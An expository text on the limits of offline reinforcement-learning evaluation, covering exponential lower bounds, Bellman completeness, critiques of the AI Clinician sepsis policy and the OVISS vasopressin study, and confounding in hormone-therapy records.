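Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that errors can grow like this under conditions that make ordinary regression easy. Their first condition is *realizability* for every policy, not just the target, which means that the chosen family contains each policy's true Q-function. Their second condition is that the log covers the features well, in the sense that the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$, averaged over the log, equals $1/d$, the highest value possible when feature vectors have length at most 1. If this eigenvalue were tiny, some combination of features would be nearly zero throughout the log, and regression could not determine its coefficient.

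These conditions let an analyst estimate every coefficient from a modest number of records when there is only one decision, but with $H$ decisions, estimating a policy's value to within a constant error can require on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records.

For example, in a version with 8 features and 20 decisions, each of the 20 levels has four ordinary states and one special state. Action A always leads to the special state of the next level. Action B leads from each ordinary state to its counterpart on the next level, and from the special state to the next special state. The features force the special state's value to be twice the average value of action A in the four ordinary states. The log contains both actions in all the ordinary states, equally often, but has no data from the special states. The target policy starts in a special state.

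The ordinary states give no reward until the last level, where they give +1 or −1. In the first version of the problem, these two rewards are equally likely, the special states give no reward, and the policy's value is 0. In the second, the ordinary states' last-level reward averages 1/1,048,576, and the special states give rewards that add up to 1. Values double with each step back from the end, so the Q-function is linear in both versions. The logged data differ between the versions only in the average last-level reward, and detecting that difference takes on the order of a trillion records. Running the policy distinguishes the versions at the first step, where the reward is 0 in the first version and 0.5 in the second.

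The data look adequate because every feature appears equally often and the linear assumption is exactly true. With unlimited records, they would determine the right answer. Fitted Q-evaluation is unbiased here, but its variance is enormous, and the theorem shows that no other estimator can avoid the problem. Counting states instead of features would reveal that the log contains no special states, so it lacks coverage in the sense used for importance weighting. The example has only 100 states, so a log that included them all would make the problem easy.

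### The best data set chosen in advance

Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, therefore asked whether better data would remove the difficulty. In his setting, an imaginary helper chooses the data, knowing which problems are possible but not which one is real. For every state-action pair the helper picks, the learner sees the exact reward and next-state probabilities, as if from infinitely many records. For some problems, the number of different state-action pairs needed in a useful data set grows roughly as $(1/(1-\gamma))^d$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This result applies to every data set chosen in advance, so it doesn't depend on any particular measure of coverage.

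In one example, a safe action earns 0.5. Each alternative is a point in a $d$-dimensional ball and earns nothing unless it lies in a tiny region around a hidden point $w$. Actions in that region may earn a total of up to 1, or they may also earn nothing. With $d=20$ and $\gamma=0.99$, Zanette's formula implies that any data set with fewer than about 76 billion different actions will miss the region for some location of $w$.

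A learner who can interact needs only 21 trials, again with exact feedback. The chance of moving to a certain state depends on how closely the action lines up with $w$, so 20 trials reveal the 20 coordinates of $w$, and the last trial tests $w$. A fixed data set could also include the first 20 actions, and the learner could then calculate $w$. But the helper had to choose the actions without knowing $w$, so the data set would almost certainly lack the result at $w$, and the learner would still need to run that trial.

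This example depends on an unlimited, discounted horizon. Zanette notes that $dH$ well-chosen state-action pairs are enough for $H$ decisions with linear values and exact feedback. With ordinary random feedback, the interacting learner would also have to repeat the trials to estimate the probabilities.

### Too many irrelevant records

*Concentrability* is a more demanding measure of coverage. It requires that, for every policy and every step, no state-action pair is more than $C$ times as likely under the policy as in the log. The eight-feature log fails this test because it omits the special states. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that even concentrability is not enough. In their problem, $C$ is 16 and every policy's Q-function is one of two known functions. Any method still needs a number of records that grows at least as fast as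 the cube root of the number of states, and the number of states can be arbitrarily large.

The learner chooses between a safe action with a known reward and a risky one. The risky action leads to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate states, and from there to either a good outcome or a worthless one. The log samples all the intermediate states equally, including decoys that no policy can reach. The decoys lead either to the worthless outcome or to a third outcome whose reward the log omits. The risky action is better in only one of two possible worlds.

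| | Safe action better | Risky action better |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a good outcome from the hidden group | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the third outcome from a decoy | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Good outcomes in the log, as a share of intermediate records | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Third outcomes in the log, as a share of intermediate records | 3/8 | 3/8 |

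The totals are identical in the two worlds. An analyst could tell the worlds apart only from repeated records of the same state, which are scarce when there are many states. About 40 trials of the risky action would distinguish a 1/4 chance from a 1/2 chance with error rates of about 5%, however many states there are. Foster and colleagues call the difficulty over-coverage, because the task would be easy without the decoys.

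They also proved a version in which real policies generated all the records. In that version, the number of records required grows at least as fast as the smallest of three quantities: roughly the cube root of the number of states, $2^{C/32}$, and $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$. At $C=64$ the second is only 4, so this bound is a serious obstacle only when concentrability is much worse.

### Bellman completeness

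All three results leave out an assumption on which older guarantees relied. A family of functions is *Bellman complete* if updating any function in the family always gives another function in the family:

$$\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F_{h+1},\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[r+f(s',\pi(s'))\mid s,a\big]\ \text{ is in }\ \mathcal F_h.$$

Realizability concerns only true Q-functions, while completeness also concerns the wrong ones that a program produces along the way. Suppose that in the eight-feature example, with all rewards zero, the program wrongly values the last special state at 0.01. A correct update would also give the previous special state a value of 0.01. But the four ordinary states that come just before the last special state also get a target of 0.01 for action A, and the linear formula gives the previous special state twice their average, 0.02. In a complete family, a function that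 matched the update on the recorded features would also match it in the unrecorded states, so the error would not double.

With completeness and good feature coverage, the number of records that fitted Q-evaluation needs grows only polynomially with the horizon and the number of features. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the negative results together as a reason to assume completeness, since little is possible with realizability and coverage alone.

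The completeness assumption is hard to justify. Adding functions to a family makes realizability more plausible, but Foster and colleagues point out that adding even one can destroy completeness. In their example, a complete family would have to be exponentially large. Steier writes that completeness can rarely be checked in practice, and suggests testing whether errors in the update equation on held-out records grow with the horizon. In the eight-feature example, this test would not detect the problem if the held-out records came from the same log, because the formula is wrong only in the special states.

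Another remedy is to judge only policies that stay close to the data. Wang, Foster and Kakade bounded the squared error of fitted Q-evaluation by a product with one factor per step. Each factor measures how much more strongly any direction in feature space can appear among the next states, under the target policy's actions, than in the log. Over 20 steps, factors of 1.2 multiply to about 38, and factors of 4 to about a trillion.

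### Whole sequences instead of separate steps

Foster and colleagues' log consisted of separate steps, and they asked whether complete sequences would help. Complete sequences would help in their example, because every sequence that began with the risky action would show what followed. In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024), Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári showed more generally that a polynomial number of complete sequences is enough to find a good policy if every policy's Q-function is linear and concentrability holds. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan extended this to estimating a given policy's value in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025), if the analyst knows the logging policy.

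These results require linearity for every policy. According to Tkachuk and colleagues, Jia and others proved in 2024 that if the family contains only the target policy's Q-function, the number of sequences must still grow exponentially with the horizon. Foster and colleagues' result also still applies to nonlinear families.

The 2024 method had no efficient algorithm. *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (Zheng, November 2026) provides one under similar assumptions, using one regression per decision. Where the fitted values of the actions are too close to tell apart, the method uses the rewards that followed in the log. Elsewhere it uses a cautious estimate, the highest fitted value minus a margin. That estimate lies between the true values of the worst and best actions, so some mixture of the two would have that value. Each regression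 target is therefore the value of a real policy. Such values are linear by assumption, so the method no longer needs completeness.

These results change what is possible in principle, but the amount of data they require is still impractical. Suppose there are 20 decisions and 10 features, $C$ is 2, and the analyst wants an error of at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 20. Tkachuk and colleagues' formula for estimating a value gives about 41 trillion sequences, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zheng's explicit formula gives more than $10^{21}$, assuming 95% confidence and a coefficient vector no longer than 20. In the 20-choice lock, $C$ is 1,048,576 rather than 2. The methods might work with far fewer sequences, but nobody could cite these guarantees for a log of realistic size. Zheng's guarantee is also only that the chosen policy is close to the best one, which doesn't show that it meets a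 safety limit.

Other recent work tries to measure whether a particular log is good enough. *Q-MMR* (2026) gives an error bound that requires realizability but not completeness. The bound depends on the average square of a set of learned weights, which measures coverage. This average must be very large in the hard examples, because otherwise the bound would contradict the theorems, so a large value could serve as a warning. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) reweights each regression towards the states and actions that the target policy would visit. Errors then shrink from one round to the next, but errors in the weights add to the final error.

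### Error growth with trained neural features

The theorems concern worst cases, and a trained neural network might produce much better features. Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, tested this on six standard control tasks. They trained a network on each task by ordinary trial and error, took its final policy as the target, and used the network's last hidden layer as the features. They started each log with a million records from the target policy and added records from other policies.

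More data usually made the estimates worse. With a related method called least-squares temporal difference learning, adding two million records of random behaviour raised the typical error from 2.2 to 16.9 for the hopper robot and from 13.9 to 67.8 for a two-legged walker. The true values were around 320 to 340. In 24 tests of fitted Q-evaluation that added a million records from a weaker policy, the error exceeded 1,000 in 9 tests and was larger than the difference in value between the target and the weaker policy in 19. In some cases the error grew exponentially from round to round.

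The team had even used the true errors to choose the best tuning for each method, which nobody with only a log could do. However, the researchers acknowledge that these logs were easy for importance weighting, because at least a third of the data came from the target policy. They also kept the features fixed, so a method that learned features suited to evaluation might do better. The experiments show that error growth can happen in ordinary tasks, but not how often it would affect a well-designed analysis.

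### Claims that a trial was unnecessary

These problems show that a large number of records and good feature coverage are not enough to justify skipping a trial, though they don't show that any particular log is inadequate. The justification also depends on how the analyst produced the estimate. A bound based on known propensities, like the one Thomas and colleagues used at Adobe, assumes nothing about the form of the Q-function. On the 20-choice lock, it would be so wide that the result would be inconclusive. Fitted Q-evaluation, by contrast, always produces a definite number. Resampling the log would reveal the noise in the eight-feature example, but not an error caused by the chosen functions' inability to represent the updates.

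Jiang and Li argue that assumptions acceptable for training a policy should not automatically be accepted for evaluating it, because each one makes the estimate less credible. Anyone who cites a fitted value as proof should therefore either explain, from knowledge of the system, why the family of functions is complete or nearly complete, or show that the target policy stays close to the recorded states and actions.

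The theorems count only records and trials, so they don't settle whether a trial that could injure someone is worth running.

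## The AI Clinician for sepsis: a strong claim resting on few comparable patients

In intensive care, adopting a bad policy and rejecting a good one can both lead to deaths. Much of the research on learning treatment policies from records concerns sepsis, a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with fluids through a drip and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels, but their doses vary widely. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a program on hospital records to recommend doses. Without using the program to treat anyone, they estimated that patients would do far better under its policy than under their doctors'.

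### Learning doses from past patients

The team trained the program on 17,083 sepsis admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database from a teaching hospital in Boston. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units, drawn from a Philips database. Each patient's record covered up to 72 hours in four-hour steps, with 48 variables such as blood pressure and laboratory results.

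A clustering algorithm sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states. Fluids and vasopressors each had five dose levels, including zero, which gave 25 possible actions. The only reward, 100 points if the patient survived and −100 if not, came at the end and was discounted by 1% for each step of delay.

The team counted how often each action led from one state to another in the Boston data, built a model from these counts, and computed the policy with the highest expected reward in that model. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the program would recommend only doses that doctors had used fairly often in the same state. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a later reply to critics, reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen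 the recommended action more than 5% of the time. The log therefore has some data on the recommended action at each step, but it may still contain very few whole courses of treatment like the ones the program would give.

### Choosing among 500 policies

To estimate the policy's value, the team used the self-normalised weights described in the Adobe case, which medical papers usually call *weighted importance sampling*:

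$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\hat\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $G_i$ is the discounted reward for patient $i$, and $\hat\mu$ is the estimated probability that doctors chose each action. A deterministic policy would give zero weight to any patient whose doctors departed from it even once. The team therefore evaluated a softened version, which takes the recommended action 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining 24 actions.

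The team built 500 such policies, each from a different random 80% of the Boston patients, and tested each on the remaining 20%. They kept the policy with the highest bootstrap 95% lower bound. After only a few policies, the best lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound. But picking the highest of 500 bounds without correcting for that selection overstates the confidence. The Philips data offered a fairer test because the team chose the policy before evaluating it on those patients' data.

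In that test, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the value of the program's treatments was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians".

A rough calculation shows how extreme the estimate is. A stay with the full 72 hours of records has 18 steps, so survival is worth 100 × 0.99<sup>17</sup>, or 84.3 points. If every stay were that long, the actual hospital mortality of 16.4% would give a value of 56.6, close to the doctors' 56.9. A policy under which every patient survived would score 84.3, slightly less than the AI Clinician's 84.5. Shorter stays can score higher, so the estimate allows for some deaths, but among no more than about 8% of patients. The paper notes that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. It is more likely that a few surviving patients carried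 most of the statistical weight in the estimate than that nearly everyone would survive under the policy.

### The shortage of comparable patients

Under the softened policy, the recommended action has a probability of 99% and each of the others about 0.04%. If a doctor departs from the recommendation once, the patient's weight is therefore about 2,400 times smaller, other things being equal. Almost all the weight goes to patients whose doctors made the recommended choice at every step.

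Stays in the Boston data averaged about 14 steps. If doctors agreed with the program 90% of the time, independently at each step, about 18,000 of the 79,073 Philips patients would match it throughout. At 70% agreement the number would be about 540, and at 50% about five. The true numbers would be higher because agreement comes in runs, since a stable patient may need no drugs for days. But many of the extra matches would be patients who were never very ill.

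The main text of the AI Clinician paper gives no effective sample size. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports that a related sepsis policy had an effective sample of "only a few dozen" out of 3,855 patients. Komorowski and two others from the AI Clinician team co-wrote that paper. With 40 equally weighted patients and a mortality of 16%, the usual 95% margin is about ±11 percentage points. A sample of that size could not detect a policy that saved three more patients in every hundred, which would be a major advance.

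A large dataset can still yield a small effective sample. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated a policy for anti-clotting treatment after a stroke. The policy was trained with conservative Q-learning, which penalises actions that are rare in the data, yet the effective sample size was only 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%. The largest weight was about $10^{15}$. A doubly robust estimate with clipped weights differed from a purely model-based one by 0.055, more than the study's tolerance of 0.02.

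The bootstrap may not reveal this shortage. If five patients carried nearly all the weight and were a random draw from the Philips patients, there would be a 41% chance that all five survived. If they all did, nearly every resample would show almost complete survival, and the interval would look reassuringly narrow. Komorowski and colleagues described the bootstrap as "safe enough in high-risk applications, such as healthcare". But Hanna and colleagues, whose work they cite, recommend exact bounds when safety must be strictly guaranteed.

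### A high score for giving no drugs

The team also estimated the value of never giving fluids or vasopressors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Withholding both treatments from every patient with sepsis is very unlikely to save lives, so the result casts doubt on the evaluation method.

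Komorowski and colleagues replied that the estimate for this policy discards patients who received drugs, and so reflects only the healthiest. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because its recommendations were very different from this policy. Patients in the Philips data received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the program's policy. The program had therefore not simply learned to do nothing, but the bias could still have affected its score.

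Importance weighting is supposed to correct for the better health of untreated patients. The correction fails if almost no severely ill patients go untreated throughout, or if untreated patients differ from the rest in ways that the state doesn't record. Both are likely here, because doctors rarely withhold treatment from very sick patients and know much more about them than the state, which only records which of 750 groups a patient belongs to. A policy that recommends unusually high doses could have the same two problems.

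Jeter and colleagues argued that the program could also look good by disagreeing with doctors in difficult cases, because patients who died despite good care would then count against the doctors but hardly at all against the program. The weights would correct for this too if the sample were large enough and each patient's condition were completely recorded, but they may not when there are few comparable patients. Keeping the best-scoring of 500 policies could then favour those whose scores were most inflated in this way.

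Another part of the critique is weaker. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system with hourly steps, using 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, and showed one patient for whom the rebuilt system recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model trained on different patients and that one example proves little. They also noted that the patient's own doctors had tolerated the low pressure for more than 10 hours.

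The original paper also offered evidence that did not depend on weights. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and it rose as the gap widened. But confounding could easily produce the same pattern. The gap may partly reflect how worried the doctor was, because doctors may give unusual doses to patients they see deteriorating, and those patients are more likely to die whatever the dose.

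*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that doctors often withdraw vasopressors because a dying patient has moved to comfort care, not because the patient has recovered, and that past records don't label the reason. A program trained on these records might then learn to withdraw the drug from very sick patients. Komorowski and colleagues anticipated this and excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them at the end of the record and died within 24 hours. That probably removed many cases of comfort care. But because the rule depends on the patient's death, it could also have removed patients who died because doctors stopped the drug too early.

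### Estimating what doctors would have done

Unlike Bing's random draws, doctors' choices have no recorded probabilities, so an analyst has to estimate the logging policy from past decisions. The estimates need to be *calibrated*, meaning that across cases where a dose has an estimated probability of 30%, doctors should have chosen it about 30% of the time.

Small errors multiply along a sequence. If a model understates the doctors' probabilities by 10% at every step, the weight after 14 steps is 4.4 times too large. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes the error if it affects every patient equally, but if it affects only the sickest patients, they count 4.4 times too much relative to the others.

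*Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that poorly calibrated estimates of the behaviour policy can make an evaluation highly inaccurate, even in a simple navigation task. On sepsis records, deep neural networks were badly calibrated. A much simpler method, based on what doctors did for the most similar patients, was better calibrated and led to better evaluations. So an analyst can't assume that the most sophisticated model of doctors' behaviour gives the most reliable weights.

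The AI Clinician's advantage was sensitive to how patients were grouped into states. Komorowski and colleagues kept its policy fixed and estimated the doctors' policy in 500 ways, each using a different grouping. The program's lower bound was above the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4% of these versions, so in about a third the advantage was no longer clear. The team explained that they had deliberately selected the policy with the best estimate and discarded models that gave low ones. But that selection doesn't show which version of the doctors' policy is correct, and the interval from any one version does not include this uncertainty.

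### Scores that depend on the analyst's choices

The evaluation method and the definition of the reward can also change the result. In *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations using sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, and the performance of the learning algorithms varied significantly with both choices. In some cases, a policy that chose doses at random scored higher than the trained policies.

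They also found that many published studies omitted simple comparisons, such as a random policy or direct imitation of doctors. These comparisons take little effort and can expose a faulty evaluation, as the no-drug policy did. A high score for random doses is a good reason not to trust a similar score for a trained policy, though it doesn't show whether the training or the evaluation went wrong.

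Some researchers avoid weighting by using ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from the same Boston records, in which they can calculate any policy's value exactly. That value is exact only for the simulator, whose designers had to decide what happens after doses with too little data. By default, such a dose has the average effect of the better-recorded doses in the same state. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) compared this default with a rule that ends the simulated stay after such a dose.

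| Policy | Rare doses have an average effect | Rare doses end the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.782 | 0.416 |
| Random choice | 0.780 | 0.008 |

Choosing at random looks almost as good as medical care under the default rule but disastrous under the other, where even the doctors' score falls by nearly half. We can't tell from the records which rule is closer to the truth, because the rules differ over doses that rarely appear in them. The paper therefore calculates bounds that hold for any rule, similar to the partial identification used for peer review.

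A model can also pass a demanding test without being reliable for new treatments. Komorowski and colleagues used their model of how patients' conditions change to simulate 2.5 million courses of illness under the doctors' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. The agreement is excellent, but the simulation tested the model on the doctors' choices, for which the data are most plentiful, rather than on the program's.

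### Treatments paired with the wrong measurements

The four-hour steps can also pair a treatment with measurements taken after it began. Suppose a patient's blood pressure drops at 1:00, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 1:15, and the pressure is normal from 1:30 until 4:00. The average from midnight to 4:00 is close to normal, so the record seems to show a doctor giving the drug to someone who didn't need it. Jeter and colleagues warned that a program could learn from such records to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

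The sepsis data contain other information that doctors did not have when they chose a treatment. MIMIC-III dates laboratory results by when staff took the sample, so the AI Clinician had some results earlier than the doctors could have. When Luo and colleagues prepared a similar data set, they removed the amount of fluid given in the current four hours from the description of the patient, because it was part of the action. If it stays in, patients can be assigned to different states because of the treatment they received, and the estimated propensities then no longer describe how doctors choose between treatments for similar patients.

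The usual correction is to describe the patient using only measurements from the previous window. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found that this can reverse cause and effect. For example, if a patient's blood pressure drops at 4:30 and the doctor starts the drug at 4:45, the record pairs the drug with the normal pressure from before 4:00. The drop appears in the next set of measurements, as if the drug had caused it. They also examined intensive-care records of insulin treatment, looking at cases in which a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same window. Grouping the data into windows reversed the order in more than 70% of these cases, and wider windows made reversals more common.

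Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial to see whether this affects treatment. They used 30 virtual patients from a diabetes simulator that US regulators accept as a substitute for some animal studies, and changed the simulator so that the time between decisions varied at random. A competent simulated clinician produced the records. The team trained three algorithms, including conservative Q-learning, on these records and on versions with regular time steps, then had each resulting policy treat the virtual patients.

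All the policies trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings. Fitted Q-evaluation predicted that policies trained on grouped data would do 1.5 to 3 times as well as the simulated clinician, but they only matched it or did worse.

The evaluation missed the fault because it used the same altered records as the training. More patients would not have helped, since their records would have contained the same false sequence of events. With the original timings, the predictions were reasonably accurate. The simulation was simpler than a real hospital, and its decision times didn't depend on how ill the patient was, so the size of the effect may differ in sepsis. It still shows that a policy can do harm despite a favourable retrospective evaluation.

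Shorter steps may reduce the problem. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2026), policies with one- or two-hour steps had the best overall performance and stability under a fixed model of doctors' behaviour. But shorter steps mean more decisions per patient, and so more factors in each importance weight. A three-day stay has 72 one-hour steps, compared with 18 four-hour steps.

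### When to start vasopressin

A 2025 study by Kalimouttou and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*, known as OVISS, addressed a narrower question. The program's task was to decide when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine for septic shock, a form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a medical website, the study included 14,453 patients from four data sets and used 3,608 of them for training.

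The projected odds ratio for death was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91), meaning the odds of dying would be about a fifth lower if the program guided the timing. The narrow interval suggests that chance is not the main concern. Deciding when to start one drug also leaves far fewer ways to depart from a policy than choosing among 25 dose combinations every four hours, so confounding is the more likely weakness.

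In *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to help clinicians judge such studies, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) credit OVISS with testing its model on three outside data sets and checking its assumptions in many ways. But the model described patients using only 14 variables, and the records lacked important information about antibiotics, bacterial cultures and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. A team that starts vasopressin promptly may also give the right antibiotic promptly, in which case the analysis could attribute lives saved by the antibiotic to vasopressin.

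The study reported an E-value of 1.46, meaning that an unrecorded factor could account for the whole estimated benefit if it were associated with both vasopressin use and death by a risk ratio of about 1.46 each. The same formula gives about 1.27 for the upper end of the confidence interval, so a weaker factor could make the result statistically inconclusive.

Murray and colleagues also question the rewards and the comparisons. The program lost 20 points for a death and gained one each time the norepinephrine dose fell, so 20 reductions could offset a death. One of the simple rules it was compared with was to wait until 12 hours after the onset of shock, although guidelines and other evidence favour an earlier start. Doing better than that rule is therefore weak evidence that a complex program is needed.

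Randomised trials suggest a smaller benefit. A meta-analysis of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, the odds ratio from OVISS corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.88, near the favourable end of that interval. The trials don't refute OVISS, because they mostly tested whether the drug helps rather than when to start it. Some later analyses of trial data suggest that timing matters.

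### Small changes and prospective trials

Gottesman and colleagues concluded that records are most reliable for refining existing practice, because a policy close to the doctors' own has a larger effective sample. Pei, Bo and colleagues built a sepsis policy on this principle in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026). A language model trained to imitate doctors assigns a probability to each of the 25 dose combinations. The system samples several candidates from those probabilities, and another program selects one, mainly by its estimated long-term value.

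With $N$ candidates, the new policy can make an action at most $N$ times as likely as the imitation model does. But with two candidates and 14 steps, a patient's weight could still reach $2^{14}$, or 16,384, if the imitation were perfect. On held-out patients from MIMIC-III, the new policy scored 0.214 higher than the doctors by a doubly robust estimate (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Pei and colleagues acknowledge that drawing candidates from an imitation of doctors does not guarantee coverage for every selected action. Their evidence also comes only from past records, so unrecorded causes and timing errors could affect it, as they could the earlier results.

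Prospective tests of such systems are rare. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026 that trained policies on existing data. Only three tested their policies in a prospective human trial, while two used simulations and 45 relied on past records alone. None of those three is among the sepsis dosing studies the review cites. When the AI Clinician appeared, Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the team planned to try it in British hospitals. But in their 2019 reply, its designers called it "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and said it needed prospective testing.

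The records don't show whether the AI Clinician is safe or beneficial, so they don't justify adopting it without a trial. They don't make a strong case for a trial of the whole policy either, because the same evaluation also favoured giving no drugs. The case for a trial of vasopressin timing is stronger, since doctors already use the drug and existing trials haven't ruled out a benefit. Before either system influences treatment, a hospital could run it on live data without showing doctors the recommendations. This would reveal missing measurements and timing errors, but it could not show whether following the recommendations would save lives.

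## Hormone therapy after menopause: records that favoured a treatment and a trial that did not

Hormone replacement therapy relieves menopausal symptoms such as hot flushes. When observational studies suggested that it also protected women against coronary heart disease, doctors increasingly prescribed it for prevention, although no trial had tested that use. A large randomised trial later did, unlike with the sepsis policies, so researchers could check whether the observational studies were right.

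### Two studies with opposite results

The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, ran an observational study and a trial in parallel. In the observational study, women and their doctors decided whether to use the therapy, and researchers recorded what followed. In the trial, each woman had an equal chance of being assigned to the hormone group or the control group.

According to *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018), hormone users in the observational study had 40–50% less coronary heart disease, but the trial's organisers had to stop its hormone arm early because the rate of the same disease was dangerously high. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

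Kallus and Zhou's analysis used data from 48,458 women in the observational study and 13,594 in the trial, so a shortage of records doesn't explain why the observational data were misleading. The conflict also extended beyond heart disease. According to *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding* (2018), the observational records showed a statistically significant benefit to blood pressure for women aged 62 to 73, the opposite of the trend in the trial.

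Companies have made the same mistake. Kallus and Zhou cite eBay, where records of user searches made search advertising look effective until a randomised trial showed otherwise. The records left out how loyal the customers were and what they already intended to buy.

### Healthy users or missing early harm

Confounding is one explanation for the hormone results. Women who chose the therapy may also have exercised more and eaten better, which would have protected their hearts with or without hormones. Epidemiologists call this healthy-user bias. Confounding could also have made the therapy look less beneficial than it was, since women with worse symptoms were more likely to get a prescription.

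The other explanation is timing. Hernán and colleagues argued in 2008 that differences in timing and length of follow-up could account for much of the gap. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 women start the therapy and 1,000 similar women don't. In each group, 100 women have weak arteries and a 5% chance of a heart attack each year, and the other 900 have no risk. The therapy raises the first-year risk for women with weak arteries to 50% and has no effect after that.

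By the end of the first year, 50 users and 5 non-users have had a heart attack. In the second year, about 2.5 of the remaining 950 users and 4.75 of the remaining 995 non-users have one. A study that enrolled women at the start of the second year would find a 45% lower rate among users, although the therapy had caused 45 heart attacks in the first.

In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) analysed a version of the observational data that included women who had been taking hormones for up to 20 years. They treated time since starting the therapy as a strong unrecorded cause, and cited a reanalysis that resolved the discrepancy between the observational study and the trial by accounting for it.

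If the problem is timing, an analyst can address it by following each woman from the day she started hormone therapy, provided the records include starting dates. But if users exercised more and nobody recorded it, no reanalysis can recover that information.

The therapy's effect may also depend on age. Kallus and Zhou describe a medical theory that oestrogen slows the early build-up of plaque in the arteries but worsens existing plaque. The trial included few younger women, so its result is weaker evidence about them.

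### A limit on the effect of an unrecorded cause

If an unrecorded cause could have had any effect at all on who received a treatment, the records say little about the treatment's value. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced, puts a limit on that effect. Let $\mu$ be the propensity an analyst would estimate from the recorded information, and $\mu^*$ the true propensity given the unrecorded cause as well. The model assumes that

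$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{\mu^*/(1-\mu^*)}{\mu/(1-\mu)}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

The sensitivity parameter $\Gamma$ is the largest factor by which the unrecorded cause may have raised or lowered the odds of treatment. At $\Gamma=1$ there is no confounding. If $w=1/\mu$ is the recorded weight, the true weight lies between $1+(w-1)/\Gamma$ and $1+\Gamma(w-1)$.

Suppose half of all patients received a treatment and 10% of the treated patients were harmed. The propensity is then 0.5 and the weight is 2. With $\Gamma=2$, the true propensities lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and the true weights between 1.5 and 3.

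To see what this means for the harm rate, consider the two halves separately. The treated patients had a rate of 10%. If the others had received the treatment, their rate could have been at most twice as high or half as high, so between 5% and 20%. Giving the treatment to everyone would therefore harm between 7.5% and 15%. In general, for a recorded harm rate $h$ of at most $1/(1+\Gamma)$, the true rate lies between

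$$h\left(\mu+\frac{1-\mu}{\Gamma}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad h\,\big(\mu+\Gamma(1-\mu)\big).$$

More records would make the estimate of the 10% more precise, but the range would stay just as wide. The same is true of the range from missing coverage in the peer-review case.

Kallus and Zhou's method, which divides by the sum of the weights, gives a wider range here, from 5.3% to 18.2%. It reaches 18.2% by giving every harmed patient a weight of 3 and every unharmed patient a weight of 1.5, which makes the average weight 1.65. But the treated patients are half of the total and must represent all patients, so their weights must average 2. The wider range therefore includes harm rates that $\Gamma=2$ rules out.

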